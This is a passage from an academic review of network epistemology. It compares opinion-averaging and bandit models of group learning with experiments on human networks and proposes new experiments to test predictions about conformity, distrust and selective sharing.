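Models in which agents average their neighbours' opinions predict that people with more links have more influence, whether or not they know more. In a star network of ten people who give equal weight to every opinion they see, including their own, the hub's first opinion gets 36% of the weight in the final consensus and everyone else's gets 7%. In a ring, everyone's gets 10%.

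Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested this by asking groups of 40 people to estimate quantities and letting them revise their answers after seeing their neighbours'. As the model predicts, the final estimates shifted towards the first guesses of the best-connected people. Zollman notes that Brandts and colleagues had found the same two years earlier. Groups with a dominant central member were more likely to become less accurate. Groups in which everyone had the same number of links became more accurate, which simple averaging does not predict. If everyone has equal influence, averaging brings individual estimates closer together but doesn't change their mean. The mean can improve only if people with poor estimates, on balance, revise them more than people with good ones.

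A result from Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson (2015) contradicts the averaging model more directly. In the model, if everyone is equally reliable, a complete network should be among the best, because it gives everyone equal weight and errors cancel out as far as they can. But in one of their experiments, both individuals and the group as a whole made smaller errors in a small-world network than in a complete one. The model also could not explain the results in the two networks that Corazzini and colleagues (2012) compared, although their participants did fail to discount repeated information properly, as the model assumes.

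So the averaging model seems reliable in predicting that central people have disproportionate influence, which supports the warnings about hubs in earlier sections. The model is much less reliable for predicting which of two networks without a dominant hub will do better.

### Searching for good solutions

The experiments above gave people all their clues at the start, whereas in search experiments people have to find information by trying things. Most group search experiments use a "landscape" of many possible solutions instead of a bandit problem with two options. Similar solutions tend to have similar payoffs, so people can improve step by step, but they may get stuck on a solution that is better than any similar one and miss a better one elsewhere in the landscape.

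Šešelja reviews two computer-based experiments, by Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) and by Derex and Boyd (2016), in which less connected groups found better solutions. Members of these groups kept exploring different possibilities, while members of well-connected groups tended to converge early. This is the mechanism behind the Zollman effect, and finding it in people working on a different kind of task is encouraging.

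Mason and Watts (2012) found the opposite. Groups of 16 people searched a hidden landscape while seeing what their neighbours had found, and the networks that spread information faster did better. (Zollman's survey wrongly lists this study among those in which limiting information helped, but Šešelja reads it correctly.) Šešelja attributes the result to participants being able to adopt a neighbour's solution and still look for something better. In the basic bandit model, however, an agent who switches to A learns nothing more about B. These experiments therefore test whether people have to stop exploring when they copy a success, which depends on the task the experimenter sets.

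People are also less predictable than simulated agents. Agents in most of the models follow the same rule throughout, but Wisdom and Goldstone (2007) found that participants used very complex strategies to learn from others, and that how much they imitated changed over time and with the social setting.

None of this research tests the Zollman effect on bandit problems, for which Zollman proposed it. In the bandit experiments listed in the 2025 survey, people worked alone, and the experiments with groups in networks used landscape problems instead. Zollman warns against applying results for individuals to groups without further checks.

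### Larger and more realistic networks

Few communities look like a ring of ten people. Researchers on the PolyGraphs project have written software that can run the bandit model on large networks, including networks taken from real-world data. They plan to find patterns in small artificial networks first and then look for them in the larger ones, where they may be harder to see.

*Ignorance in Social Networks* covers the small networks. It finds that agents who discount their neighbours' evidence take longer to reach the truth, which agrees with O'Connor and Weatherall's results for distrust. It also finds that ignorance can last longer in some networks than in others of the same density. Density, the best predictor among Zollman's small networks, therefore does not fully explain how long ignorance lasts.

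Density is also a poor way to compare communities of different sizes. A ring of 16 people has 13% of its possible links, while a ring of 1,000 has 0.2%, although everyone still has two neighbours. Size affects the models' predictions too. In Rosenstock and colleagues' communities of 100, the shape of the network hardly affected accuracy but greatly affected speed. If real communities are large and their members are honest learners, network structure may affect how quickly they find the truth more than whether they find it. This does not apply to conformists, who can remain divided in a network of any size.

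Using real network data answers only part of the objection that the models are unrealistic. A record of who emails whom shows where information could travel, but not whether people pass on their results, whether their colleagues believe them, or what would make someone abandon a line of research. Modellers can put the same simple agents into a network of any size, so using a larger network doesn't test the rules the agents follow.

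Other researchers have called for the models to draw more on data. Martini and Fernández Pinto argue that modellers can calibrate simulations of science with empirical information, and Harnagel did so for a landscape model using publication records. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes combining simulations with empirical methods as largely unexplored, and Zollman wrote in 2025 that many of the models' large-scale predictions remained untested.

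### Experiments that would test the models

The most direct test would give groups of people the bandit problem, with some groups connected in a ring and others in a complete network. One obstacle is that the predicted effect is small. The table shows roughly how many groups of ten each condition would need for an 80% chance of detecting the differences found in simulations, at the 5% significance level.

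| Comparison | Predicted success | Groups needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Honest learners, hardest problem: ring or complete network | 97% or 89% | about 155 |
| Strong conformity (k = 0.1): ring or wheel | 87% or 57% | about 30 |
| Random network: no conformity or strong conformity | 96% or 55% | about 15 |

The first comparison would take about 3,100 people, three times as many as in Chandrasekhar and colleagues' experiments. Testing the predictions about conformity would take far fewer. But real participants could not play for thousands of rounds, so experimenters would first have to simulate a shorter game and recalculate the numbers.

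Experimenters could create conformity by paying people for agreeing with their neighbours. If a 100% success rate in a round earns a dollar, then k = 0.1 means adding ten cents for each neighbour who chose the same action and subtracting ten cents for each who did not. This would test whether conformity has the consequences Weatherall and O'Connor predict. To find out how strong conformity is without such payments, experimenters could show some groups only their colleagues' results, and other groups the results with names and faces.

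The same game would show how often people try B when they think A is better. In Kummerfeld and Zollman's simulations, the ring did better when agents seldom explored, and the complete network did better when they explored often. Measuring this rate in a real group would therefore help predict which network suits it.

A different experiment could test for distrust by showing participants identical test results from sources with different stated opinions and measuring how far each participant's credence moves. Under O'Connor and Weatherall's rule with m = 2, people should move 80% as far as they would with full trust when the source's credence differs from theirs by 0.1, 20% as far when it differs by 0.4, and not at all when it differs by 0.5 or more. If most people still move a little at a difference of 0.8, the model predicts long delays in reaching agreement rather than permanent splits.

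The model of selective sharing predicts an effect large enough to test easily. In an experiment, two groups of participants would start with a credence of 0.25 in B and see five unfavourable ten-trial results, passed on by someone who wants them to prefer A. Only one group would also be told that there were 20 tests in all and that the sender passes on every unfavourable one. By the earlier calculations, credence in B should fall to about 0.01 among people who take a typical set of five such results at face value, and rise to about 0.83 among people who reason correctly about the missing 15. Comparing the two groups would show how many people allow for selection when they have the information to do so, and how much a public register of tests could achieve.

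None of these designs includes the kind of error that Palmer made. An experimenter could give some groups a measuring tool with a hidden fault that makes B look worse than it is. In half of these groups everyone would use the faulty tool, and in the other half two members would have a sound one. More trials would not help the first half, however well they shared their results. The second half would show whether the other members take the two unusual sets of results as a sign that their own tool is faulty, or decide that those two colleagues are unreliable.
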